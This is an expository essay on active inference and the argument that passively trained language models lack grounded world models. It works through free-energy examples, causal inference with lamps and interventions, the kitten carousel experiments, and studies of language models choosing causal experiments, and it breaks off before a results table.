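# Active Inference Arguments That Passive Language Models Lack Grounded World Models

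## Active inference and how language models are trained

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive, learn and act. It came out of neuroscience, largely through the work of Karl Friston at University College London. The theory holds that perception, learning and action all serve to reduce the mismatch between what a system predicts and what it senses. An animal that senses more cold than it predicted can revise its prediction or move into the sun.

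Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn by predicting, in their case the next piece of a text. Several leading active inference researchers have compared the two kinds of predictor and judged the language models deficient. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that an organism's model must capture the sensory consequences of its own actions, and that the models generative AI learns passively differ in this respect. Readers need to know what active inference means by a model, and what training does to a language model, to judge that argument.

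### Generative models and free energy

Active inference starts from the fact that every organism must remain within a limited set of states to stay alive (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024, *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*). A fish out of water has left that set, and being out of water is an improbable state for a fish. Information theory measures the improbability of an observation o by its surprisal, −ln p(o), the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. Surprisal does not refer to the feeling of being startled. It is zero for an observation that was certain to occur and rises as the observation becomes less probable.

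The probability p(o) comes from a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. For example, an object in front of the eye produces an image on the retina, and the object is hidden because the animal observes only the image. A generative model needs at least two parts. The prior, p(s), gives the probability of each hidden state s before any observation. The likelihood, p(o|s), gives the probability of each observation if that state holds. Their product is p(o,s), the joint probability of state and observation.

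Perception runs the model backwards, from the image to the object. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, the posterior p(s|o), but it requires p(o), which is a sum over every possible hidden state. In an example from *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026), a small model with 80 unknowns, each with 10 possible values, needs a sum of 10^80 terms, which is too many for any brain or computer to add up.

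Variational free energy is the way around the problem. Instead of computing the posterior, the system holds an approximate belief q(s) and improves it step by step. ("Belief" here means a probability distribution and nothing more, so a worm or a thermostat could have one.) Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, define the quantity to minimise as

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

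where E_q means the average over hidden states, weighted by the belief q. To see what this measures, replace p(o,s) with the equal product p(s|o) p(o). The term ln p(o) does not depend on s, so it comes out of the average:

F = −ln p(o) + E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)]

The first term is the surprisal. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, here the belief, is from another, the correct posterior. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprisal and equals it exactly when the belief is correct. F is useful because a system can calculate it from its own belief, model and observation, without knowing the posterior or p(o).

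For example, an animal's food may be either near or far, each with a prior probability of 0.5. The animal picks up a smell with probability 0.8 if the food is near and 0.2 if it is far. The overall probability of a smell is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so when the animal smells something, the surprisal is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. By Bayes' rule, the correct belief that the food is near is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

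| Belief that the food is near | Surprisal | Gap to the correct posterior | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (belief left unchanged) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (overconfident) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

Leaving the belief at 0.5 puts free energy 0.223 nats above its minimum. Jumping to certainty also overshoots the minimum, because the smell is good evidence but not proof, and the excess happens to be the same.

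Researchers in the field disagree about where an organism's generative model is. Many philosophers treat it as something like a map in the brain, whose structure resembles that of the world. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston reject this, arguing that an organism's internal states encode only the belief q, while its adaptive behaviour brings about the generative model, which is not encoded anywhere in the brain. Searching for a map among a neural network's internal states is therefore much less informative on their view than on the first.

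### Acting to change the observation

In the example, the animal cannot get F below 0.693 by revising its beliefs. This is the surprisal of the smell, which is fixed once the smell has arrived, and perception can at best bring F down to it. To lower F further, the animal would have to act so that it senses something else.

A prior can describe how often food happens to be near. In active inference, it can also describe the states that an animal of this kind normally occupies, so that a preference takes the form of an expectation. Suppose the animal's prior for food being near is 0.9, which gives a smell probability 0.74 and no smell probability 0.26. Smelling nothing then has a surprisal of 1.347 nats. The animal can lower its confidence that food is near from 0.9 to 0.69, the correct posterior, but this doesn't change the surprisal. If it walks until it picks up the smell, the new observation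 has a surprisal of only 0.301 nats.

Perception reduces the gap between belief and posterior, and action reduces the surprisal. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston count the use of one quantity to cover both among the theory's key innovations. They apply it even to muscle control, where the motor system predicts how the limbs will feel and reflexes move the limbs until the prediction holds.

Choosing what to do next raises a further problem. Free energy is a function of an observation, and, as Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, note, it cannot decide between futures that nobody has observed yet. For planning, the theory uses a different quantity, expected free energy. The system considers a policy π, meaning a sequence of actions, predicts what it would sense under that policy, and scores the result:

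G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π))]

Here p̃(o) is the probability of an outcome under the system's preferences, KL is the same divergence as before, and the averages are over the outcomes predicted under the policy. Lower scores are better. The first term is low when the policy leads to preferred outcomes. The second lowers the score according to information gain, which is how far the coming observation would move the system's beliefs. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* calls these two parts pragmatic value and epistemic value. De Vries attaches preferences to hidden states instead of observations and divides the score into risk (how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones) and ambiguity (how uninformative the observations will be).

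In the food example, the second term can decide what the animal does. The animal starts again from the even prior and can sniff upwind, where the smell probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 as before, or downwind, where the probability of a smell is 0.5 wherever the food is. Both policies predict a smell half the time, so the preference term is the same for both. Sniffing upwind will move the belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, an expected information gain of 0.193 nats, while sniffing downwind gains no information. The animal therefore sniffs upwind, without needing a separate curiosity drive.

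The source of the preferences is not part of the formula. In an organism, they may reflect what keeps it alive. In the simulated eye-movement task that Pezzulo, Parr and Friston describe, the modellers set the feedback "correct" as the preferred outcome.

Active inference presupposes a boundary between a system and its surroundings. This boundary is called a Markov blanket, the set of sensory and active states that statistically separate the system's inside from its outside. External states influence the inside only through sensory states, such as activity at the retina, and internal states influence the outside only through active states, such as muscle contractions. Once the blanket's states are known, the internal states give no further information about the external ones, or vice versa. According to the free energy principle, which builds on this partition, any system that stays distinct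 from its surroundings can be described as if it modelled them and acted to keep its sensations expected.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston argue that asking how to test active inference is a category error, because it is a framework for stating hypotheses and only the particular generative models that researchers build within it make predictions. That seems a fair account of how the field works, but it creates a problem for the argument about AI. If the framework makes no predictions of its own, its mathematics cannot show that a language model lacks anything. The critics then need further premises about what language models learn, and those premises can be tested against evidence.

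### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in stages.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. The network processes a passage and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program then computes the loss from the probability assigned to the actual next token, −ln p(next token | preceding tokens). It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then repeats the process on more text.

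That loss is a surprisal. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.693 nats, the same as for the animal's smell and for the same reason. The losses over a passage add up to the surprisal of the whole passage, so a language model is a probability model of text in the ordinary sense. In this respect it does resemble active inference, and the theory's proponents acknowledge this. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that the predictive objective of generative AI resembles their own framework.

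Pretraining differs from active inference in two ways. First, the loss has no term for hidden causes. The network outputs the probability of the next token directly, so it does not need an explicit belief q or a bound on the surprisal. Whether something inside it comes to represent the people and objects in the text has to be investigated. Second, the network's predictions during pretraining do not affect which text it reads next. Pretraining lowers surprisal by changing the network's weights, whereas the animal kept its model and lowered surprisal by walking to where it would sense something else. In this debate, "passive" refers to this lack of action. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues define passive training as training on data that others have selected and curated, as opposed to data that the learner gathers by acting.

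Developers then fine-tune the model on much less data. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the same loss but train on examples of good answers, usually so that the model responds to a question instead of continuing it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Agentic fine-tuning extends this to tasks with several steps. The model might write some code, run it, read the error message and try again, so what it learns from depends partly on what it did. Its weights then change according to how the attempt turned out.

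A running language model can call a search engine or a code interpreter and receive the output as further input. Its action then changes its next observation, as an animal changes what it sees by walking. But people normally use a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model whose weights no longer change, so whatever it finds out lasts only as long as the text it is working with or the notes it has stored. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) describes both agents of this kind, which join pretrained models to tools and an external memory, and an active inference agent with a Markov blanket as systems that navigate using internal models.

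*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* observes that the literature on predictive brains usually assumes an organism learns, predicts and acts in one continuous loop, with no distinction between "training" and "runtime". In their 2026 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues accept that AI systems that control robots can have an interactive stage after the passive one, but note that it typically takes up far less time than pretraining and comes after language has already supplied the scaffold. Their complaint is therefore that action comes late and contributes little, not that these systems never act.

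### Two senses of "world model"

Much of the disagreement about language models turns on the phrase "world model", which people use for two different things.

The term "world model" sometimes means a representation of the current state of an environment, written as a distribution over states s. An animal that believes with probability 0.8 that food is near has a world model in this sense, and so does a program that tracks which rooms in a story have their lights on. At other times the term means a model of how states change under action, written as a distribution p(s′|s,a) over the next state s′ given the current state s and an action a. An animal with this kind of model can predict how likely food is to be near if it walks upwind or stays where it is.

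Active inference researchers require a model of how the world changes under action. In their 2024 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues add this transition function to the prior and the likelihood as a third component of the models used for planning. In the eye-movement task that illustrates it, the simulated subject has to remember where a target appeared and look there when signalled. Its model tracks the direction of gaze, which changes with the subject's own decisions; the location of the target, which stays fixed; and the stage of the task, which advances whatever the subject does. The subject needs all three to work out what it would see if it moved its eyes now. An active inference system also meets the paper's definition of (basic) sentient behaviour only if its generative model includes the consequences of action. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues also define a world model as hidden states of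 the environment together with a transition model that depends on action.

A system can have a world model in either of the two senses without the other. It might represent the present state of things accurately but be unable to predict the effects of its own interventions. An organism can also manage with very little representation of its surroundings. Some active inference models of whisking in rodents contain expectations about the touch that follows a whisker movement of a given size, but no explicit beliefs about objects. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues cite the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. Most of the variation in its neural activity reflects a largely built-in system for sequencing its own movements, and the same patterns appear when experimenters hold the worm still. They count this as a minimal grounded model, although it is mainly a model of the worm.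 By their standard, then, a detailed picture of the world does not make a system grounded, and a language model could have a far richer picture than the worm without being grounded.

A transition model must also predict the effects of actions correctly, and a record of past actions may not be enough to learn them. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which differs from observing its value. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers models for robots, warns that conditioning on recorded actions does not isolate their effects, because an unobserved condition may have influenced both the action and the outcome. For example, a log might show that animals that walk upwind usually find food. If those animals set off only after smelling the food, a model trained on the log would overestimate how much walking upwind helps an animal that has smelled nothing.

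## The case that passively trained models lack understanding

The difficulty of learning what actions do from a record of past actions is part of a larger argument that a system that only receives data cannot really understand what the data are about. Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston made this argument in *Generating meaning*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* online in 2023 and in print in 2024. Pezzulo works at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, Parr at Oxford and Cisek at the University of Montreal. Clark is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex.

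Besides his university post, Friston had a commercial interest in such comparisons. VERSES (2025), a company that then developed active inference software, identified him as its chief scientist in its December newsletter. The newsletter also summarised his view that traditional machine learning cannot truly learn to be curious, and that active inference will be much more efficient than deep learning. The following June, VERSES (2026) announced that it would discontinue AI research and development and had accepted Friston's resignation. It cited limited capital and the state of its product, among other reasons, so the closure is weak evidence for or against the theory.

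### The argument step by step

The argument of *Generating meaning* comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Living things have generative models that serve to control the interactions with the world that keep them alive.
2. To do this, a model must capture the sensory consequences of the organism's own actions.
3. By acting, an organism intervenes on its world and constantly puts its best model to the test. This anchors the model to the body and the world.
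4. Anchoring of this kind is essential to genuine understanding.
5. Generative AI systems learn their models passively, without intervening on anything.

Conclusion: generative AI systems trained in this way lack something that genuine understanding requires.

Proponents of the argument accept that a language model has a generative model, but they deny that it is anchored to the world. Clark (2024) concedes even more in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, an essay for TIME magazine. He finds it a little too quick to say that ChatGPT models only the text people produce, while brains model the world. He argues that words already describe patterns among looks, tastes and sounds, so a system that learns from them has "a real window onto our world". Researchers therefore cannot refute the argument just by finding that a language model represents things outside the text, because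 Clark would expect some of that.

The conclusion about AI follows from premises 4 and 5 alone. The first three premises describe organisms and support premise 4 only indirectly. If true, they show that animals anchor their models by acting, but a different kind of system might anchor its model in another way. Premise 5 is easier to check, and it fits pretraining better than agentic fine-tuning.

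### Three claims inside the fourth premise

Premise 4 combines three claims:

- **Causes.** Only a system that intervenes can tie its model to what causes what.
- **Words.** Words mean something to a speaker because they rest on sensorimotor models, meaning models of how movement changes sensation, that the speaker already had.
- **Mattering.** Things matter only to a system that must keep itself alive.

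Clark illustrates the claim about causes with his cat. When he sees the cat he usually sees his furniture too, but neither causes the other. Treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing and scratching. A creature that only observed would see both pairings occur regularly. If it could act, it might carry the cat into the garden and find that the furniture stayed behind, while treading on the tail would still cause a wail there.

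Text contains what Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail" of such actions and their effects. He compares a language model to someone who has the results of every past experiment but cannot run a new one. I think this comparison narrows the claim considerably.

A person with that library would know a great deal about causes, because every experiment in it was an intervention by somebody. But they could not settle a question that nobody had tested, or check a result that looked wrong. The claim could therefore mean that someone must have intervened or, more strongly, that the learner must have. Text that reports experiments meets the weaker requirement.

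In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) take the strong reading, writing that what counts for agency is that the action is "my" action. Animals have dedicated circuits for recognizing their own actions. When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the motor command, or of the expected result, to the sensory systems, which then cancel the sensations that the movement produced. The sensations that remain are more likely to come from outside. A learner with such a signal can separate its own effects from other events, while a reader of someone else's records has to rely on the records to make that distinction. This is an advantage, but it doesn't establish that the reader must fail, because that depends on how much causal information text contains.

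In their 2026 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues argue that people learn words as labels for experience they already have, whereas a language model learns the words first. Their example is the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". A person who hears it learned the word "fragile" after handling objects and perhaps breaking some. Clark makes the same point about the sentence "The cat scratched the person who trod on its tail", which he thinks people truly understand only because they have learned what actions do.

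Some evidence from humans and other animals supports this picture. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024), which Clark co-wrote, describes research on three-month-old infants, who cannot grasp objects well or understand other people's goal-directed actions. Handling toys with Velcro mittens helped the infants learn to recognise and make sense of the same actions in an experimenter who wore something similar.

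Brains seem to reuse their navigation systems to deal with other subjects. As a rat explores an enclosure, place cells in its hippocampus fire at particular locations, and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced ones. In one experiment that Pezzulo and colleagues review, rats pressed a lever to start a sound of changing pitch and released the lever at a target frequency. Cells of both kinds fired at particular pitches. In another, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, and brain scans during later judgements about the characters showed a pattern compatible with a grid-like code. These findings make it plausible that human concepts rest on older sensorimotor systems, although neither experiment tested whether a word could have meaning without those systems.

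The claim about mattering starts with how an animal regulates its body, for example by predicting that it will run short of water and drinking before that happens. Clark argues that such predictions matter in a special way because they keep the animal alive. Pezzulo and colleagues add that the system regulating the body gives an organism its own signals of success and failure, whereas developers usually supply an AI system's goals. On this view, a language model can describe a broken cup as bad, but the broken cup can't be bad for the model in the way it can be for a person.

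*The Problem of Meaning* argues that the information in a computer means something to its users but nothing to the computer. The argument is about whether anything matters to the system, and it does not depend on how the system learns words. As a remedy, the paper proposes an artificial agent for which minimising expected free energy is its own norm rather than one imposed by a user. The paper also considers the objection that such an agent might be only a model of autonomy, much as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent, and that real autonomy might require a material body.

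### Which claims could be true without the others

Actual and possible systems can meet some of the three claims' conditions without meeting them all. The sports coach in the table, an example from the 2025 article, is a program with no body that learns which advice helps athletes by giving advice and modelling how they then perform.

| System | Intervenes on its environment | Has words that rest on earlier sensorimotor models | Must keep itself alive |
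|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roundworm | Yes | No (it has no words) | Yes |
| Robot that handled objects before it learned words and runs on mains power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Digital sports coach | Yes | No | No |
| Language model after pretraining | No | No | No |

One column depends on another. A sensorimotor model is partly a model of one's own movements, so a system whose words are based on one has also acted. But a system can act without its words being based on such a model, as the coach illustrates.

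The claims themselves are also independent. If a language model could learn causes well from text, the claim about causes would be false, but the word "fragile" might still mean nothing to a system that had never handled anything. If words get their meaning from the community that uses them, as some theories of reference hold, a language model could refer to cats even if it was a poor judge of what makes them scratch. And if a goal supplied by developers were enough for things to matter to a system, the claim about mattering would fail without affecting the other two.

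This makes "genuine understanding" hard to argue about. Someone could agree that nothing matters to a language model and still hold that it understands chemistry. Another person might accept that it correctly predicts the effects of every action but deny that it understands anything, because nothing matters to it. They would disagree only about what "understanding" means. A critic who wants to show that language models lack understanding needs to specify which of the three things is missing and why understanding requires it.

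### Later versions of the argument

Clark's essay, published in January 2024, also considers what would change if AI systems began to act. He notes that algorithms in online advertising and political campaigning already do something similar, since they can post a message, measure how people respond and adjust. He thinks that more powerful systems that learned from the effects of their actions in this way would begin to move from a second-hand view of the world to something closer to the grasp that active beings have.

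Clark then lists three things the systems would still lack. They would have no bodily needs to anticipate. They would not take part in a culture of science and art, through which people share knowledge and test each other's models. They also would not be "knowing knowers", who think of themselves as having beliefs and can therefore set out to check them. Only bodily needs are obviously connected with staying alive. A system could in principle dispute a claim, and run an experiment to settle it, without needing food or a body. Clark writes that none of the three is obviously off-limits for AI, so he regards the gap as large but not permanent.

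The most outdated part of his essay is the claim that AIs had no practical ability to intervene on the world and so could not test or improve their own models. Language models can now use tools and be fine-tuned to act as agents, so they have some means of testing, though it may not be the kind he had in mind.

Di Paolo and colleagues are more cautious. They call the learning of current models passive and say the models do not appear to have true understanding, but they take no position on the models' cognitive status and allow that near-future systems might change it. They also argue that embodied theories of mind would not be weakened much if language models did turn out to be cognitive agents, because the models' understanding would then rest on the embodied experience of the people who wrote their training text.

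That reply preserves the embodied theory of human minds but requires rejecting premise 4. If understanding can rest on other people's experience, a system can understand without experience of its own. Few critics of *Generating meaning* would dispute that somebody must have acted at some point.

By August 2025, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston were asking how developers should build robots and other embodied AI, and they described three routes. Developers could keep training systems passively on human-made data, adding video and signals about the body's position. They could also have systems learn by acting on their physical surroundings, or by acting together with people as children do.

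The paper concedes that agency may be unnecessary if the training data are large and diverse enough, since the data could then contain every contingency that matters. It also accepts that, for many applications, it may not matter whether a working robot "understands" anything. Its main objection to passive training is that human-made data may impose a ceiling, because a learner that cannot experiment is confined to what people already know and express. This goes too far if it means that such a learner can discover nothing, because a reader of two separate literatures may notice a connection that neither group of writers saw. The objection is stronger if limited to questions that no existing record can answer, which a system would have to investigate.

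The authors acknowledge that learning by action would be a difficult improvement to make. Physical robots wear out and respond with delays, and existing methods work poorly in noisy surroundings. They also warn that people have fewer opportunities to oversee systems that learn autonomously, and that such systems may find strategies nobody can interpret. Learning with people therefore interests them, because they hope it would give AI systems a model of the world that humans share. They describe this approach as largely unexplored, and it is unknown whether it would work.

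In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues shifted their criticism again, this time to embodied AI built on language models. Developers of vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and produce robot movements, often start from a pretrained language model and add the other abilities to it. Pezzulo and colleagues now object to this order of development rather than to a lack of action. They argue that it reverses the order found in humans, where language came after models of the physical and social world, both in evolution and in childhood.

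Some of their evidence complicates the case for learning by action. They report that grid cell activity, and some of the spontaneous activity of the hippocampus, can appear before an animal has any experience of navigation. Action then calibrates a system whose structure is largely in place. An individual animal therefore gets much of its model of space from something other than its own actions. They can answer that evolution shaped this structure through the actions of the animal's ancestors, and that action still aligns it with the animal's surroundings. But this answer again allows a system to benefit from interventions it did not make itself.

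The 2026 paper also contains the clearest concessions in the series. It says it is unclear whether mostly passive training will ever run into fundamental limits, and which features of biological learning are essential rather than accidents of evolution. It adds that many biological details may prove unnecessary for engineering, and that passive and active learning may converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space. In 2023, *Generating meaning* had called testing models through action "essential" to genuine understanding. Only Pezzulo and Cisek co-wrote both papers, so the later concessions can't be attributed to Clark, Parr or Friston. However, Parr and Friston had already conceded in 2025 that enough data might make agency unnecessary.

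Convergence would most damage the claim about causes. If a system trained on recorded data and an animal that explored a room ended up with the same map of it, including what would happen if they moved, they would differ only in how they got the map. The authors would then need to explain why that history matters for understanding. Their claim about words does provide an explanation, because it holds that meaning depends on what a speaker experienced before learning to talk. The claim about mattering would be unaffected, because a map can be accurate whether or not its owner has any stake in the room.

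## Learning cause and effect from text

The same observations can fit opposite causal explanations. The claim that only a system that intervenes can tie its model to cause and effect starts from this sound mathematical point.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose two lamps, A and B, stand in the windows of a locked building, and a neighbour notes every night which of them are on. Over time the notes give these probabilities:

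| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A off | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The lamps agree on 80% of nights, and each is on half the time. Perhaps A controls B through an unreliable switch. A is then on with probability 0.5 and B matches it with probability 0.8, so both are on with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as observed. But B might instead control A, which gives the same result. Or a hidden timer might control both lamps, with A always following it and B following it 80% of the time. Each of these wirings would produce every number in the table, so the neighbour can't learn which is right by watching the lamps, however long they watch.

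Someone with a key can find out by turning lamp A on by hand. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability that B is then on as P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)), to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(B = 1 | A = 1). The ordinary probability is 0.8 whatever the wiring, but the probability after an intervention depends on it:

| Wiring | Chance that B is on after someone turns A on | Chance that A is on after someone turns B on |
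|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B controls A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A timer controls both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Turning A on by hand disconnects it from whatever normally controls it. If B normally controls A, A being on is no longer evidence about B, which is still on half the time.

Suppose the visitor turns A on for ten nights and finds B on for eight of them. That result is about 6.9 times as probable if A controls B as if B controls A (0.8⁸ × 0.2² against 0.5¹⁰). Ten more nights of watching would not change the odds. Active inference represents this difference in its information gain term. For an agent that gives each wiring a probability of 0.5, turning A on once has an expected information gain of about 0.05 nats, and watching has none.

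Observation can reveal more about causes when there are more than two variables. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler are unrelated, but either can wet a lawn. On days when the lawn is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler ran. If two unrelated things become related in this way once you know the state of a third, the causal arrows probably point from both into the third. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, give the general rule that observations settle the direction of arrows like these but can leave others open, and that an agent needs interventions or further assumptions to settle the rest. This rule holds only if the learner observes every common cause and influences do not happen to cancel each other out. The claim that a pure observer can learn nothing about causes is therefore slightly too strong, but the lamps example shows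 that observation alone cannot answer some questions.

### Kittens in a carousel

The best-known animal evidence for the importance of acting comes from an experiment published in 1963 by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They reared kittens in the dark and, for three hours a day, put them in a lit carousel in pairs. One kitten could walk, and its movements pulled along the other, which rode as a passenger, so the two received much the same visual stimulation.

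Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, where a sheet of glass covers a shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the sides apart, while those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that movements an animal produces itself are crucial for developing visual skills.

In a follow-up published in 1970, Hein and colleagues let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens later succeeded on the cliff with the eye they had used for walking and failed with the other. This makes it unlikely that passengers fail because riding discourages them from responding to what they see. The learning was also narrow, since what the kittens learned by walking about and watching the results didn't carry over to their other eye. Knowing that one lamp controls another doesn't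 depend on which eye you look through. The experiments are about coordinating sight with movement, so they provide little evidence about abstract causal knowledge.

Other researchers had difficulty replicating the carousel result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had simply paid less attention to their surroundings. They let some passive kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and these kittens did learn to distinguish the deep side from the shallow one.

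Even if the original result is correct, it does not apply easily to language models. The passive kitten saw how its view changed but had no access to the other kitten's motor commands, whereas text usually reports both actions and their results.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, used a similar design to study something closer to abstract causal knowledge. Participants had to work out which of four objects switched on a machine, and whether it needed all of those objects at once or any one of them. A group of 102 adults, the explorers, chose their own tests. Another 102, the observers, each watched one explorer's tests and results. When the machine needed all of the objects in the set at once, 69% of explorers identified exactly the right set, compared with 45% of observers.

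Each observer had the same evidence as an explorer, so a perfect reasoner would have done equally well in either group. The difference must come from how people use evidence. An explorer runs a test because it bears on a hypothesis they already have in mind, whereas an observer has to work out what the test was for. Choosing the interventions helps people a good deal, but it isn't necessary, since observers still scored far above the 6% expected from random guessing among the 16 possible sets.

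A further 102 participants proposed tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead. Among those whose machine needed all the right objects at once, only 12% identified the right set. Samiei and colleagues infer that people benefit from seeing the outcomes of the tests they choose, and that planning tests is not enough. That is plausible, but seeing results from someone else's tests may also have confused these participants.

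### Reading about other people's interventions

The main reply to the claim about causes is that text is full of descriptions of interventions, including scientific papers, repair manuals and forum posts by people who changed one line of a program and reported what happened. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

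The lamp example shows why this is right. If the visitor leaves a note saying "I turned A on for ten nights, and B was on for eight", any reader can calculate the same 6.9, because the formula does not depend on who pressed the switch. The note must be true, and the visitor must not have chosen the nights by looking at B first. A note recording only that A and B were usually on together would not help, so a reader of text has to distinguish reports of interventions from reports of coincidences. Clark grants that text preserves a trail of actions and their effects, but leaves open whether a reader can make this distinction.

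Critics of language models sometimes cite evidence that supports the reply to their argument. In *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025) argue that language models extract correlations, while an agent that acts for a purpose and perceives the consequences "experiences causation". They also cite findings that children of about 24 months infer causes from watching other people act, and use what they infer to plan their own interventions. These findings show that a child can learn some causal links without acting on them, though the children had already spent two years handling things, so it remains open whether a learner with no history of action could do the same.

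Some researchers have argued that a passively trained system cannot properly use such records. Pearl wrote in 2018, in a passage quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, that a system that only optimises some property of observed data, without reference to anything outside the data, remains at the level of association. On his view, such systems cannot reason about actions and experiments. Willig, Zečević and colleagues, who called language models "causal parrots", argued in 2023 that the models repeat causal facts found in their training text and should not be expected to generalise. If so, a passively trained system should fail on causal structures missing from its training data.

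### An imitator that had never acted

Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training an agent only on records of someone else's experiments. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, with new strengths of influence and levels of noise. The first five steps were for experimenting, enough to set each variable once, to either 4 or −4, and see how the others responded. The agent was then told to make one particular variable as high as possible. To do this reliably, it had to infer from the experiments which variable to set and in which direction.

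The training data came from a hand-written expert program that set every variable in turn, worked out the graph, and took the best action. The agent, a neural network, learned to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. The agent took no actions of its own during training.

Lampinen and colleagues also removed from the training data every graph in which D influenced E, directly or through other variables. This left 1,277 possible structures, in which D and E could still be correlated because a third variable might influence both. In the test graphs, D was on the main route of influence to E, and the agent had to raise E. In one of the two test conditions, the best action was to set D, which had never affected E in any training episode.

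In these tests the agent could act for the first time, and it earned close to the maximum reward. A cruder method might also have scored well, so Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with those of four simple strategies:

- repeat the experiment that produced the highest value of the goal variable;
- repeat the experiment that changed the goal variable most, reversing its sign if the change was downward;
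- set the variable with the strongest overall relationship to the goal variable in the observed values;
- do the same after controlling for the other variables.

The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more closely than they matched any of these. In another version, only five of ten variables mattered, and the agent received a cue about which ones. It learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations that the training data did not contain.

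This generalisation depended on the variety of training structures. When Lampinen and colleagues cut their number to 428, the agent did worse on the new graphs, and with 195 it did poorly. A learner that reads about only a few kinds of experiment may therefore learn little beyond those kinds.

They then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. In a text game, the model earned a reward for choosing an object that was unique in one feature, either colour, shape or texture, but the model was not told which. In each of three experiments, it changed one feature of an object to make it unique and learned whether choosing that object earned a reward. After these experiments, it had to choose among three new objects, each unique in a different feature.

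The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could generalise to the missing feature, whichever one it was, but only if the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. When the missing feature was texture, it did drastically worse if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. The expert always tried texture last, so these examples never showed it trying texture at all.

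The results contradict the prediction that a passively trained system cannot go beyond the causal structures in its data. But the agent learned in training how to find causes, and it still had to experiment to discover each new graph. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments, or let the agent only watch the variables vary naturally, it performed much worse. They acknowledge that their graphs were small, had no feedback loops, and allowed only a few possible experiments. They say that active learning can be substantially more effective or efficient in humans, animals and artificial agents, and they expected actively fine-tuned models to develop more robust strategies.

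### Language models as experimenters in 2026

Researchers now give language models causal problems in which the models choose the experiments. In these studies, models often interpret evidence well but do less well at deciding what evidence to collect.

The best result comes from the machine task of Samiei and colleagues, where OpenAI's GPT-5 found both the right objects and the right rule in 22 of 24 trials when the machine needed all the objects at once, compared with 34 of 51 human explorers. When they succeeded, GPT-5 took about 10 tests on average and humans about 11. Weaker models did much worse, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. Samiei and colleagues stress that models remained below the "top" humans, but they define these as participants with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. They also conclude that models do not consistently gain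 from choosing their own tests, but their comparison can't establish this because every model chose its own tests and none watched somebody else's.

Larger problems are harder for language models. Deb and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a small table of measurements of four to seven unnamed variables, allowed them a limited number of interventions, and asked for the causal graph. On the same problems, they ran PC, a standard algorithm from the 1990s that infers a graph from statistical tests, with an added simple rule for choosing interventions. The scores below combine the share of proposed arrows that were correct with the share of true arrows that were found. A perfect graph scores 100%.

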